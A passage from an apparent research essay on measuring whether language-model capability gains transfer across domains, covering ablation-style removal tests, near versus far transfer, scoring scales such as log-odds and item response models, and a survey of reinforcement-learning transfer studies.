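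Reasoning does not help everywhere, however. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that backtracking improved answers to arithmetic in unfamiliar number systems but worsened answers to factual questions, and that models were poor at choosing the right approach for each. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning brought no apparent benefit when models were trained in domains where a program can't check the answers. With one type of reward, the written reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered. The ability to reason at length is therefore more likely to be a bottleneck for tasks with many dependent steps than for all domains.

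### The removal test

If one new skill caused gains in many domains, blocking that skill should make the gains disappear together. To test this, an experimenter needs a copy of the model from before the jump and one from after it. They measure both copies in every domain, block the skill in the later copy, and measure again. For each domain, they then calculate the share of the gain that was lost:

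share lost = (score after the jump − score with the skill blocked) / (score after the jump − score before the jump)

Any damage to a network can lower its scores, so the experimenter also needs a control that does equal damage elsewhere. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes such a control for attention heads. The researchers silence the 2% of heads in each layer that are best at copying, then compare the effect with silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

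Here is an invented set of results:

| Domain | Before the jump | After the jump | Skill blocked | Random parts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20% | 60% | 24% | 57% |
| Medicine | 30% | 60% | 33% | 58% |
| Chess puzzles | 10% | 40% | 38% | 39% |
| Spelling | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% |

Law and medicine both lose 90% of their gains when the skill is blocked, so they probably depend on it. Chess loses only 7%, so its gain must have had another cause, even though it arrived at the same time. The spelling test checks that the model's older abilities still work.

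The scores before the jump matter because blocking a skill can lower scores on many tasks even if the model already had that skill. For example, a model that can no longer read its instructions will fail at everything. If the blocked skill caused the jump, scores should fall to their earlier level, not to zero, and blocking it in the copy from before the jump should have little effect.

A removal test shows what the finished model relies on, but not what it needed in order to develop. To find that out, the experimenter has to suppress the skill during training, as Şahin and colleagues did, or supply it in advance, as Gandhi and colleagues did. Removal can also give a false negative if another part of the network compensates.

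Step-by-step reasoning seems easy to block, because the experimenter can tell the model to answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests that do this on 43 benchmarks from different domains. Running a set of benchmarks like this before and after RLVR, with and without written reasoning, would show whether the gains in many domains depend on written reasoning.

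The block may be incomplete, though. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-8B scored 63% on a mathematics competition with its thinking mode on and 24% with it off. With thinking off, it still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer, so it was probably still reasoning. A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what produces its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers alone doesn't ensure that a model uses the reasoning it writes.

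A more precise experiment would block one behavior at a time and check which gains disappear. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) identifies backtracking and expressions of uncertainty as the behaviors that most distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. An experimenter could suppress backtracking alone with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behavior.

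### Using stored abilities and gaining new ones

A bottleneck skill gives an experiment one mechanism that serves many tasks, which grokking a single operation doesn't. But the known examples differ from the sharp left turn in when they occur and what they make possible. In large models, induction heads form 1 to 2% of the way through training, long before developers would normally do any alignment training that could fail. The networks in closed task worlds gain no ability to affect anything outside their puzzles. Reasoning models come closer, since they can act in the real world, but their gains may only reflect better use of what they learned before RLVR.

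The gains from an overhang also run out. In the example with law, medicine and engineering, even a perfect ability to follow arguments could not raise the law score above 60%, because the model knew too little law. Overcoming the culture bottleneck had a larger effect because culture let people keep adding to what they knew. The closest equivalent in AI would be a skill that helps a system learn from its own experience in any domain.

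In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models in a skill of this kind. In one of their games, the model has to cross a grid without falling into holes, using four buttons whose directions change with each new environment. It plays several rounds in the same environment and writes itself a hint between rounds. Training raised its success rate from about 18% to 45% in a single round without hints, and from 28% to 76% in the fourth round with its own hints. The model therefore got better at learning from earlier rounds as well as at the game itself.

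Chen and colleagues also report signs that this skill carries over to other domains, which makes it a promising subject for a removal test. An experimenter could withhold the hints and check whether the gains in later rounds disappear in every domain. But the hints describe only the current environment, so they don't accumulate from one environment to the next as human culture does.

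## Choosing untrained domains and a scale for measuring gains

To test whether a gain reaches many domains, an experimenter must decide which tasks count as separate domains, check that the model hasn't trained on them, and choose a unit for the gains. Each of these choices can change the result, so it is best to make them before seeing any scores.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists studying how people learn met the same problem. Around 1900, many people assumed that Latin and other demanding subjects improved a pupil's general powers of learning and attention. *Rethinking transfer* traces the roots of this idea to the ancient Greeks. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested such assumptions in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one experiment, people practiced marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they had become much faster. They were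 tested on other marking tasks before and after the practice. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practicing one task improves another only where the two have *identical elements*, and that practice can even make people worse at a similar task.

An experimenter can apply this idea by listing the facts and skills that the trained task and a candidate domain each require, then counting the overlap. But the theory doesn't specify how broad an element can be. If "thinking accurately" counts as one, every task shares it, and the theory can explain any result after the fact. Yudkowsky's common core would be an element of this kind. The list is useful only if the experimenter writes it in advance and keeps the elements specific.

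Language models can help write such lists. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used one to name the skills needed for each of 9,523 benchmark questions, then merged the 13,276 different names into 100 groups. Human annotators agreed with 84% of the assignments in a sample. Groups like these show how much two tests seem to have in common, although a model may solve a question in a way that isn't listed.

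Benchmark names are a poorer guide. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, rates how much questions demand of 18 abilities, such as attention or knowledge of a particular science. The group compared the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks was supposed to measure with those its questions actually demanded, and found no overlap in nine cases. A law test and a medical test could both mainly test careful reading.

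Education researchers call transfer from one school task to a very similar one *near transfer*. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes *far transfer* as transfer from school subjects to settings outside school. After a century of research, psychologists still disagreed about whether far transfer happens. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that they were comparing different kinds of transfer, because "far" can mean several things.

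Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance measured (such as speed or accuracy), and how much the person has to remember without a prompt. The other six concern how far the new context is from the old one in field of knowledge, physical setting, time, purpose, social setting and modality, such as speech or writing. Barnett and Ceci therefore thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

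Most of these dimensions have a counterpart in AI experiments. Modality corresponds to the format of the questions and answers, and physical setting corresponds roughly to the harness and tools. Memory demands depend on whether the prompt includes hints. If the prompt for a law test includes an instruction to check the work, a good score shows that the model can use this habit on legal questions. Without the instruction, the model also has to recognize that checking would help.

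Here is how three pairs of domains might be graded:

| Trained domain → tested domain | What they share | What differs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra → geometry | Equations, proofs, short answers that a program can check | Diagrams and facts about shapes | Near |
| Mathematics → code | Exact logic, answers that a program can check | Programming languages, longer answers, use of tools | Middle |
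| Mathematics → legal reasoning | Applying rules, following long arguments | Legal knowledge, vague terms, conflicting authorities, no automatic checker | Far |

The grades are judgments that depend on the particular tasks. A program that lists prime numbers is close to mathematics, and so is a legal question that mostly involves calculating damages. Two people could grade each pair independently, without seeing any scores. The experimenter should then report near, middle and far gains separately, because the average across ten near domains and two far ones could be high even if the far ones showed no gain.

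### Checking that a domain is untrained

Researchers who train a small model on data they made themselves can inspect all of that data. Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, so the training data certainly contained no pictures of clothing. The remaining risk is that a new task is an old one with different labels, as can happen with addition and multiplication in modular arithmetic.

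The next case is an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Suppose its developer has also disclosed the data used in post-training, the stages after the model has learned to predict ordinary text. An experimenter can search these data for legal material by meaning as well as by keyword, because a collection of mathematics problems may include some about contracts. Better still, they can take the model from before post-training and train it only on mathematics.

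Either method can show that the training behind the jump contained no law. Pope could still object that this training only helped the model use what it had read about law earlier. To test for a gain beyond that, the experimenter could invent a country with its own courts, legal terms and statutes, and ask the model to decide cases there. The model could still draw on its general knowledge of law, but it could not have memorized these rules.

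Outsiders can establish much less about a frontier model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it only as "diverse datasets". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text but names just one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. The data may include users' conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI also used AI models to generate examples for "targeted training objectives", including in domains where specialized data are scarce, and hired professionals to create data about real jobs.

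This makes it very hard to rule out training on any domain. Obscure domains would normally be the best place to test novelty, but developers also have the most reason to create extra data for them.

### Language models driving a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a surprising ability. General-purpose language models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, making the winning move in a chess puzzle and loading a dishwasher. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

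GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and cart-assembly tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Counting "robotics" as one domain in which these models had or hadn't improved would therefore be misleading.

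There is a reasonable case that this is far transfer. Williams (2026) recalls in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google researchers once needed 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn a language model into one that could output a gripper's movements. The skill of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, surprised roboticists and apparently its developer, OpenAI, too. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company had assumed at the start of the year that robotics progress would come from building on models such as its video generator, Sora, but then found that its general models could control robots directly.

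However, surprise is evidence about what people expected, and they may not have known what was in the training data. OpenAI had run a robotics team since 2024, and its public summary does not rule out robot data. Williams also notes that GPT-6 Astra had become much better at 3D modeling. If OpenAI trained it specifically for that, the gain in robotics could still be transfer, but from a domain much closer to robotics than text is. The models also act by writing and running code, a skill that developers train heavily.

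The set-up also matters. Claim 1 requires good performance without domain-specific tuning, and five practice episodes and a file of notes are a kind of preparation for the task, even though the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic found that success rates with robots depended heavily on how the model was connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already produce the movements. To use a robot test as evidence of transfer, an experimenter would again have to compare two copies of one model that differ only in their training.

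### Percentage points and log-odds

After choosing the domains, the experimenter needs a way to compare gains between them. Equal gains in percentage points, the obvious unit, can mean different things depending on the starting score. A model that goes from 5% to 15% has tripled its successes, while one that goes from 50% to 60% has increased them by only a fifth. Going from 85% to 95% eliminates two thirds of a model's errors, and a model that starts at 95% can't gain ten points at all.

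*Log-odds* take account of this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% is odds of 1 and 95% is odds of 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | −2.94 | −1.73 | 1.21 |
| 50% to 60% | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
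| 85% to 95% | 1.73 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 95% to 99% | 2.94 | 4.60 | 1.65 |

Suppose training multiplies a model's odds by 1.5 in three domains where it started at 5%, 50% and 95%. Its scores become 7%, 60% and 97%. In percentage points, the gain looks substantial in the second domain and almost zero in the other two, but in log-odds it is 0.41 in all three.

The choice of unit can change which domain appears to have improved more. If mathematics training raises a model's mathematics score from 50% to 70% and its law score from 5% to 15%, the law gain is half the mathematics gain in percentage points. In log-odds, the gain is larger in law, the untrained domain, at 1.21 compared with 0.85 in mathematics.

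The choice of scale also affects how large real gains in robotics appear. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates robot-control systems by their odds of beating a reference system. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than 9-fold in the next three months. The three-month gain was about 2.5 times the previous year's gain on a logarithmic scale, but about 14 times on a scale of plain odds, because a rise from 1 to 2.4 adds 1.4 and a further 9-fold rise adds 19.2. Playground also reports the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, which rose from 17% to 25% over the year and then to 43%. By that measure, the recent gain was 2.25 times as large.

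Log-odds are infinite at scores of 0% and 100%, and near those limits a few lucky answers can change them a lot. The simplest remedy is to choose tests on which the model starts well away from both limits. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%, so an experimenter has to correct for guessing before computing log-odds.

Gains are getting harder to measure in the leading models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, which means that leading models score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart. The researchers found that an AI judge could predict results on harder questions by comparing pairs of correct solutions to easy ones, with about a fifth of the error of a prediction from saturated scores alone. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models.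 An analogue of the sharp left turn may also produce a new kind of solution that a judge would underestimate, so using harder questions would be safer than relying on a judge.

### Item response models

Log-odds treat a test as a single block, but its questions differ in difficulty. *Item response models*, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

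P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability rises by one unit, the chance becomes 73% on a question with a discrimination of 1, and 88% on one with a discrimination of 2. If every question has the same discrimination, a one-unit gain in ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. Elo ratings in chess work in essentially the same way, with opponents in place of questions.

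Such a model can put an easy test and a hard test on one scale, as long as some AI models have taken both or the tests share questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The ADeLe Team objects that such scales are unstable because they depend on which models and benchmarks are included, and these change every few months. An experimenter can avoid some of this instability by estimating the difficulties from a set of reference models and keeping those estimates fixed throughout the experiment.

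The scales for different domains still have no natural common unit. If the experimenter fits one statistical model to law questions and another to medical questions, a one-unit gain in law may not be as large as a one-unit gain in medicine. Fitting a single model to both sets of questions gives a common unit, but it assumes that one ability underlies both, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

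### The interval-scale objection

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a true scale for AI capability. On an *interval scale*, equal steps represent equal amounts. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example, since going from 10° to 20° is the same increase as going from 20° to 30°. A test score would be an interval scale for capability only if it measured skill at the test in equal steps and that skill corresponded exactly to the capability we care about.

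Using an item response model doesn't by itself guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equal gains, because the size of each step depends on the assumed shape of the curve. With the usual logistic curve, a rise from 85% to 95% is 3 times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which often fits test results about as well, it is 2.4 times as large. An experimenter could perhaps collect questions that all discriminate equally well and get steps with a fixed meaning in log-odds. Even then, the scale would measure success at answering mathematics questions, which need not rise in proportion to mathematical ability.

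Units that look natural can have the same problem. The essay gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The objection is right about claims that depend on the size of a gain. For example, whether law improved "half as much as mathematics" depends on the two tests and the scale used. An experimenter can still make such a claim, but should report the scale and check whether the conclusion changes with another. The objection is weaker against claims that a domain improved at all, since a higher score usually indicates more of the ability even when nobody can say how much more.

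Suppose a model trained on mathematics beats its control copy in 12 of 14 far domains. That count stays the same under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. If the training had no effect and the domains were independent, the trained model would win 12 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. Scores in related domains tend to rise and fall together, though, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

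Rescaling also doesn't change a model's rank against a fixed set of reference models. An experimenter can report that the model overtook six of ten reference models in mathematics and two in law. But overtaking six doesn't necessarily mean three times as much improvement as overtaking two, because the reference models may be bunched together in one domain and spread out in the other.

Thresholds work best when they have a practical meaning, such as finishing a whole simulated cyberattack or passing a professional exam. They also help show whether gains in different domains happen at the same time, because stretching a scale can make a gradual rise look abrupt but doesn't change the training step at which a score passes a given level. An experimenter could therefore record the step at which the model overtakes the same reference model in each domain, and compare those steps.

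## How far trained gains have been found to spread

Several research groups have trained language models in one domain and tested them in others. Their results provide a baseline for cross-domain transfer that an analogue of the sharp left turn would have to exceed. Most of these experiments use RLVR, where a program checks the model's answers. The gains below are in percentage points.

### Eighteen released models

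Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Breaking Barriers*. They collected 18 models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, choosing only those with public training data. They tested each model, and the model it had started from, on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming, and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

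On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, and six improved outside it.

Two models also account for the whole average gain in trained domains: the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, which gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in programming. The other 16 models lost 0.2 points on average. Those two gains look suspicious because the starting models did so badly on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. The 7B starting model solved 0.5% of them and the 14B model 5%, while a 3B model from the same family solved 67%. The larger models can hardly have been that much worse at programming, so they probably wrote answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and training fixed this.

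Even without such problems, results from the 18 models could not isolate the effect of training in a particular domain, because each before-and-after comparison measures the effect of one developer's entire training recipe. The recipes differed in their algorithms, settings, starting models and amounts of data, and several covered more than one domain.

### Three copies of one model

Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They made three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of a much larger one. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive reasoning. Unlike the first design, this one supports causal claims, because the starting model, algorithm and settings were the same for all three copies, so any difference between their scores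 must come from the training problems or chance.

The two designs gave different results for programming training. Among the released models, those trained only on programming gained 15.4 points in mathematics, more than they gained in programming. In the controlled experiment, the copy trained on programming fell from 74.7% to 70.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and hardly changed on the three harder mathematics tests. The large gain among the released models probably came from the two suspicious ones.

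None of the three copies improved significantly outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It got somewhat better at programming, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tests, mostly from two of them. Its score fell from 52.0% to 44.7% in finance and from 26.1% to 23.3% on one medical test. It rose by 2 points on another medical test and didn't change in law.

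The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved in mathematics but got worse in its own domain. Its success on the training problems had risen a great deal, but this didn't carry over to the tests of medicine, law and finance. These subjects may have too little in common to count as one domain.

When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm, the results were similar, with a gain of 4.0 points in mathematics and a loss of 1.3 elsewhere. When they started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere. They stress that the gap between the two figures was about 5 points every time. But for the question of general gains, it matters more that performance in the untrained domains fell with one starting model and rose with another.

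The experiment also had no copy of the model trained on neutral material, so it can't separate the effect of training on mathematics from the effect of more reinforcement learning of any kind.

### Transfer grids

Other groups have trained on more domains and arranged the results in a grid, with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The six domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what code will do without running it) and questions about tables.

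In Cheng and colleagues' grid, mathematics, programming and science improved readily after training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Within mathematics and programming, training in other domains helped much more on the easier tests than on competition-level ones. They reported each model's scores from the point in training where its average across all the tests, including those in untrained domains, was highest. The grid may therefore make transfer look slightly better than it would at a point fixed in advance.

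Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found the same division with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 training problems per domain. Their logic problems are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Their puzzles come from a collection with 36 types of task. Each row of this table shows the gains from training in one domain:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
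|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved performance on the puzzles very little. Testing only one of the two skills would therefore give a misleading picture of how much gains transfer between them.

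The science column shows scores on GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The model started at around 10%, so it often failed to give a usable answer. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still below guessing, so the gain of 9 points is no evidence that the model got better at science.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in sequence. A model trained on science and then mathematics lost 12.9 points in science. A model trained in the opposite order ended up 2.5 points better at science than one trained on science alone. An experimenter who adds a second stage of training to produce a jump may therefore damage skills learned in the first.

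*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of programs that generate unlimited practice problems. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one category of problems and tested it on others. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 reported pairs of training and test categories. Training on algorithmic problems raised algebra scores by 29.1 points and geometry scores by 22.3.

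Training on games raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, although the model hardly learned to play games. In a separate test, a model trained on several games improved from 0% to only 3.3% on a game it hadn't practiced. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games taught the model to handle constraints, which also helps in algebra. That is possible, but a model that stays bad at games seems unlikely to have learned a powerful general skill from them. The training also gave a small reward for putting answers in the required format, and the models learned this first. If the original model lost marks in algebra because its answers were badly formatted, training on any category could have helped. Training a control model with only the format reward would test this explanation.

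### Wider spread among agents

In 2026, two groups reported gains that spread more evenly. Both worked with *agents*, which are models that act in an environment, such as a computer's command line, and see the result of each action.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict the environment's response instead of choosing the action. Given a command and everything that has happened so far, the model writes what the computer would display next. In one experiment, the team did reinforcement learning only on data from the terminal, where users type commands. They then tested predictions in that domain and three others:

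| Domain | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

These scores are ratings from another language model, not success rates. It compared each prediction with the real response and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But the model can't have learned from terminal data what a search engine will return for a given query. Some of the gain in search may come from better format and realism, and the team doesn't break down the gains in this experiment by type of rating. The four domains also share the task of predicting the next response.

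A second experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* tested the model on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on. After reinforcement learning on prediction, with no practice at using tools, the model improved on all seven benchmarks in which it had to act. The gains included 6.3 points on terminal tasks and 3.4 on a well-known test of fixing software. On the three benchmarks from domains outside the prediction training, it gained between 9.0 and 11.3 points. Better prediction may explain these improvements. While working on terminal tasks, the model sometimes predicted the result of a command before running it, and the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This experiment is better evidence of broad transfer than the first, because predicting a response and completing a long task have quite different formats.

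Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, divided terminal tasks into eight domains. They first trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to imitate a large and varied set of terminal sessions. Then they did reinforcement learning on about 800 tasks from just two of the domains. These are the shares of new tasks that the model solved before and after the reinforcement learning:

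| Domain | Trained on | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Yes | 43.5% | 52.2% | +8.7 |
| Systems | Yes | 26.2% | 46.4% | +20.2 |
| Graphs | No | 28.1% | 53.1% | +25.0 |
| Security | No | 21.9% | 46.9% | +25.0 |
| Data | No | 29.2% | 47.7% | +18.5 |
| Numerical | No | 45.5% | 57.6% | +12.1 |
| Building software | No | 34.4% | 45.9% | +11.5 |
| Text | No | 44.4% | 55.6% | +11.1 |

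The untrained domains gained about as much as the trained ones. The gain across all tasks was 16.9 points, compared with 21.5 when the model trained on all eight domains. Most domains had only a few dozen test tasks, so the differences between rows are uncertain, but every untrained domain improved.

The result only weakly meets the novelty requirement. Only the reinforcement learning was restricted to two domains, and the imitation stage before it had deliberately covered a wide range of terminal skills. All eight domains also use the same command line and come from the same collection of artificial tasks. By the standards for near and far transfer, transfer between many of them would count as near.

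### Similarity of tasks

These studies disagree partly because they tested transfer at different distances from the training tasks. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer at several distances from the same training. They taught a 35-billion-parameter model to look things up in a mathematics textbook while working on a proof. Its success rate rose by 31.5 points on new problems from textbooks used in training, and by 29.9 points on problems from textbooks on probability and statistics, subjects they had kept out of training.

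The model kept almost all of its gain on other subjects within mathematics, but it gained only 1.7 and 2.3 points on two benchmarks with other types of task. One involves searching documents to answer difficult questions, and the other involves learning from material in the prompt. Little of the improvement carried over to these benchmarks, even though both seem to call for the same habit of finding and using information.

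A good part of the large gain on new textbooks came from better proof writing, which the training had practiced directly, rather than from better studying. With the books, the trained model proved 79.5% of the statements, up from 51.5% before training. When Kong and colleagues took the books away, it still proved 71.7%, up from 55.7%.

Hu and colleagues tried to measure how similar domains are. They had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, execution or checking. They then calculated how much the mix of step types differed between domains, on a scale where 0 means identical mixes. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-intensive tasks. The small difference between mathematics and programming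 fits the finding that mathematics training helped with programming.

But transfer between two domains is often stronger in one direction than the other. In the grid from Yang and colleagues, logic training raised mathematics scores by 24.2 points, while mathematics training raised logic scores by only 9.0. Similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

### Coverage in earlier training

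How far gains spread may depend on how much the model already knew about the test domain. Language models read a great deal of mathematics, code and science during pretraining, but probably few puzzles about knights and knaves. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, any training that encourages careful reasoning will improve mathematics. But a model that knows little about a type of puzzle has to learn it from examples. Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues propose this explanation, which accounts for the columns of their grids much better than similarity between the training and test domains does.

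Neither group measured what was in the earlier training data, but Cheng and colleagues report a related test. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on all six domains, giving each model many attempts per problem. On competition mathematics, the trained 7B model did better when each model had one attempt, but its advantage disappeared with more than 64 attempts. The original model could already solve those problems occasionally, and training made it more reliable. On logic-grid puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the original didn't solve even with many attempts. That looks more like a new skill, and the training included puzzles of this kind.

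Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they varied the coverage of the training data themselves. They trained two copies of a model to imitate 13,600 terminal sessions each, using a narrow range of sources for one copy and a wide range for the other. The copies scored about the same after this training, but after identical reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the wider range scored much higher. It had evidently acquired skills that didn't show up in its earlier score but that helped it during reinforcement learning.

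Yao and colleagues also recorded which of 60 basic skills, such as running a test program, the main model used on each of 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that tended to appear together before training still did afterward, with a correlation of 0.83. But which tasks used similar skills changed a lot, with a correlation of 0.27. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. This is the capability overhang again, and it would explain why training on two domains improved all eight.

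The researchers were less successful at identifying the behavior responsible. Models that checked their work before finishing solved more tasks, so they rewarded checking directly, but the model only checked more often and didn't solve more tasks. Penalizing repetitive actions did help.

The coverage explanation supports Pope's objection about training data. Where gains spread widely, the model had usually already seen data from the target domain, and training on other domains did little where it probably had not. The grids therefore contain no clear case of narrow training producing a skill absent from all of the model's earlier data.

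### Size and starting point

Larger models might transfer more because they have more stored knowledge. The cleanest comparison is between the two sizes of Qwen2.5 in the six-domain grid, since both had the same training. In the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the benefits of training on other domains extended modestly to questions about tables, but logic and simulation remained hard to improve. Size seems to help a little without changing the overall pattern.

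Hu and colleagues concluded from the released models that size doesn't help gains spread, but their evidence is very noisy. In one family, the change in untrained domains went from a gain of 4.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to a loss of 5.7 at 14 billion. In another, it went from a large loss at 7 billion to a gain of 24.3 at 14 billion, though that gain is again measured from a starting model with implausibly low scores.

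A model's starting point may matter more than its size. The three copies in the controlled experiment had already learned to reason step by step, and they scored 84% on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, before further training. The Qwen3-4B model in the four-domain grid started at around 40%. If step-by-step reasoning is a bottleneck skill, the first reinforcement learning that unlocks it should produce broad gains, and later training narrower ones. That would help explain why one study found gains of about 20 points in mathematics from unrelated training while another found small losses outside the trained domain. None of these studies tested this by giving the same training to a model before and after it learned to reason step by step.

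### Learning the format of answers

Some of the spread may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. A scoring program usually looks for the answer in a particular place, such as between two tags, and counts anything else as wrong. A model that learns to put its answers there will score higher on every test that uses the same convention.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, programming or puzzles. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the instruct version had also learned to follow instructions. Training on programming raised the base version's score on a set of logic-grid puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%, but raised the instruct version's score only from 31.5% to 32.1%. The base version's gain probably came from learning to answer in a usable form, which the instruct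 version could already do, rather than from programming skill transferring to logic.

Formatting can also lower a score without any loss of skill. The same programming training lowered the base version's score on MATH500 from 56.4% to 50.8%. Li and colleagues read its answers and found inconsistent formatting that kept the scoring program from finding the result.

An even clearer case involves the *template*, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The instruct version scored 69.0% on MATH500 before training. After training on knights and knaves, it scored 73.2% with the template used in that training, but 1.8% with the standard Qwen template. Depending on the template, an experimenter could report a gain of about 4 points or a near-total loss of mathematical ability. The model clearly still had the ability, so only the 73.2% score measures it.

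Other losses in this study are harder to dismiss. Training the base version on the Countdown number game lowered its score on a set of short programming problems from 70.1% to 23.8%. Training it on ordinary mathematics problems raised that score to 82.0% but lowered its score on MBPP, another test of basic Python, from 64.8% to 39.2%. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions after the same training, a format problem is at least as likely an explanation as a change in programming skill.

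To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues continued each run until scores stopped rising, so that every model had time to learn the format, and used the same instructions throughout. They also repeated the grid with the 32B model, which follows instructions better from the start, and found much the same pattern. Formatting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the division they found between familiar and unfamiliar domains.

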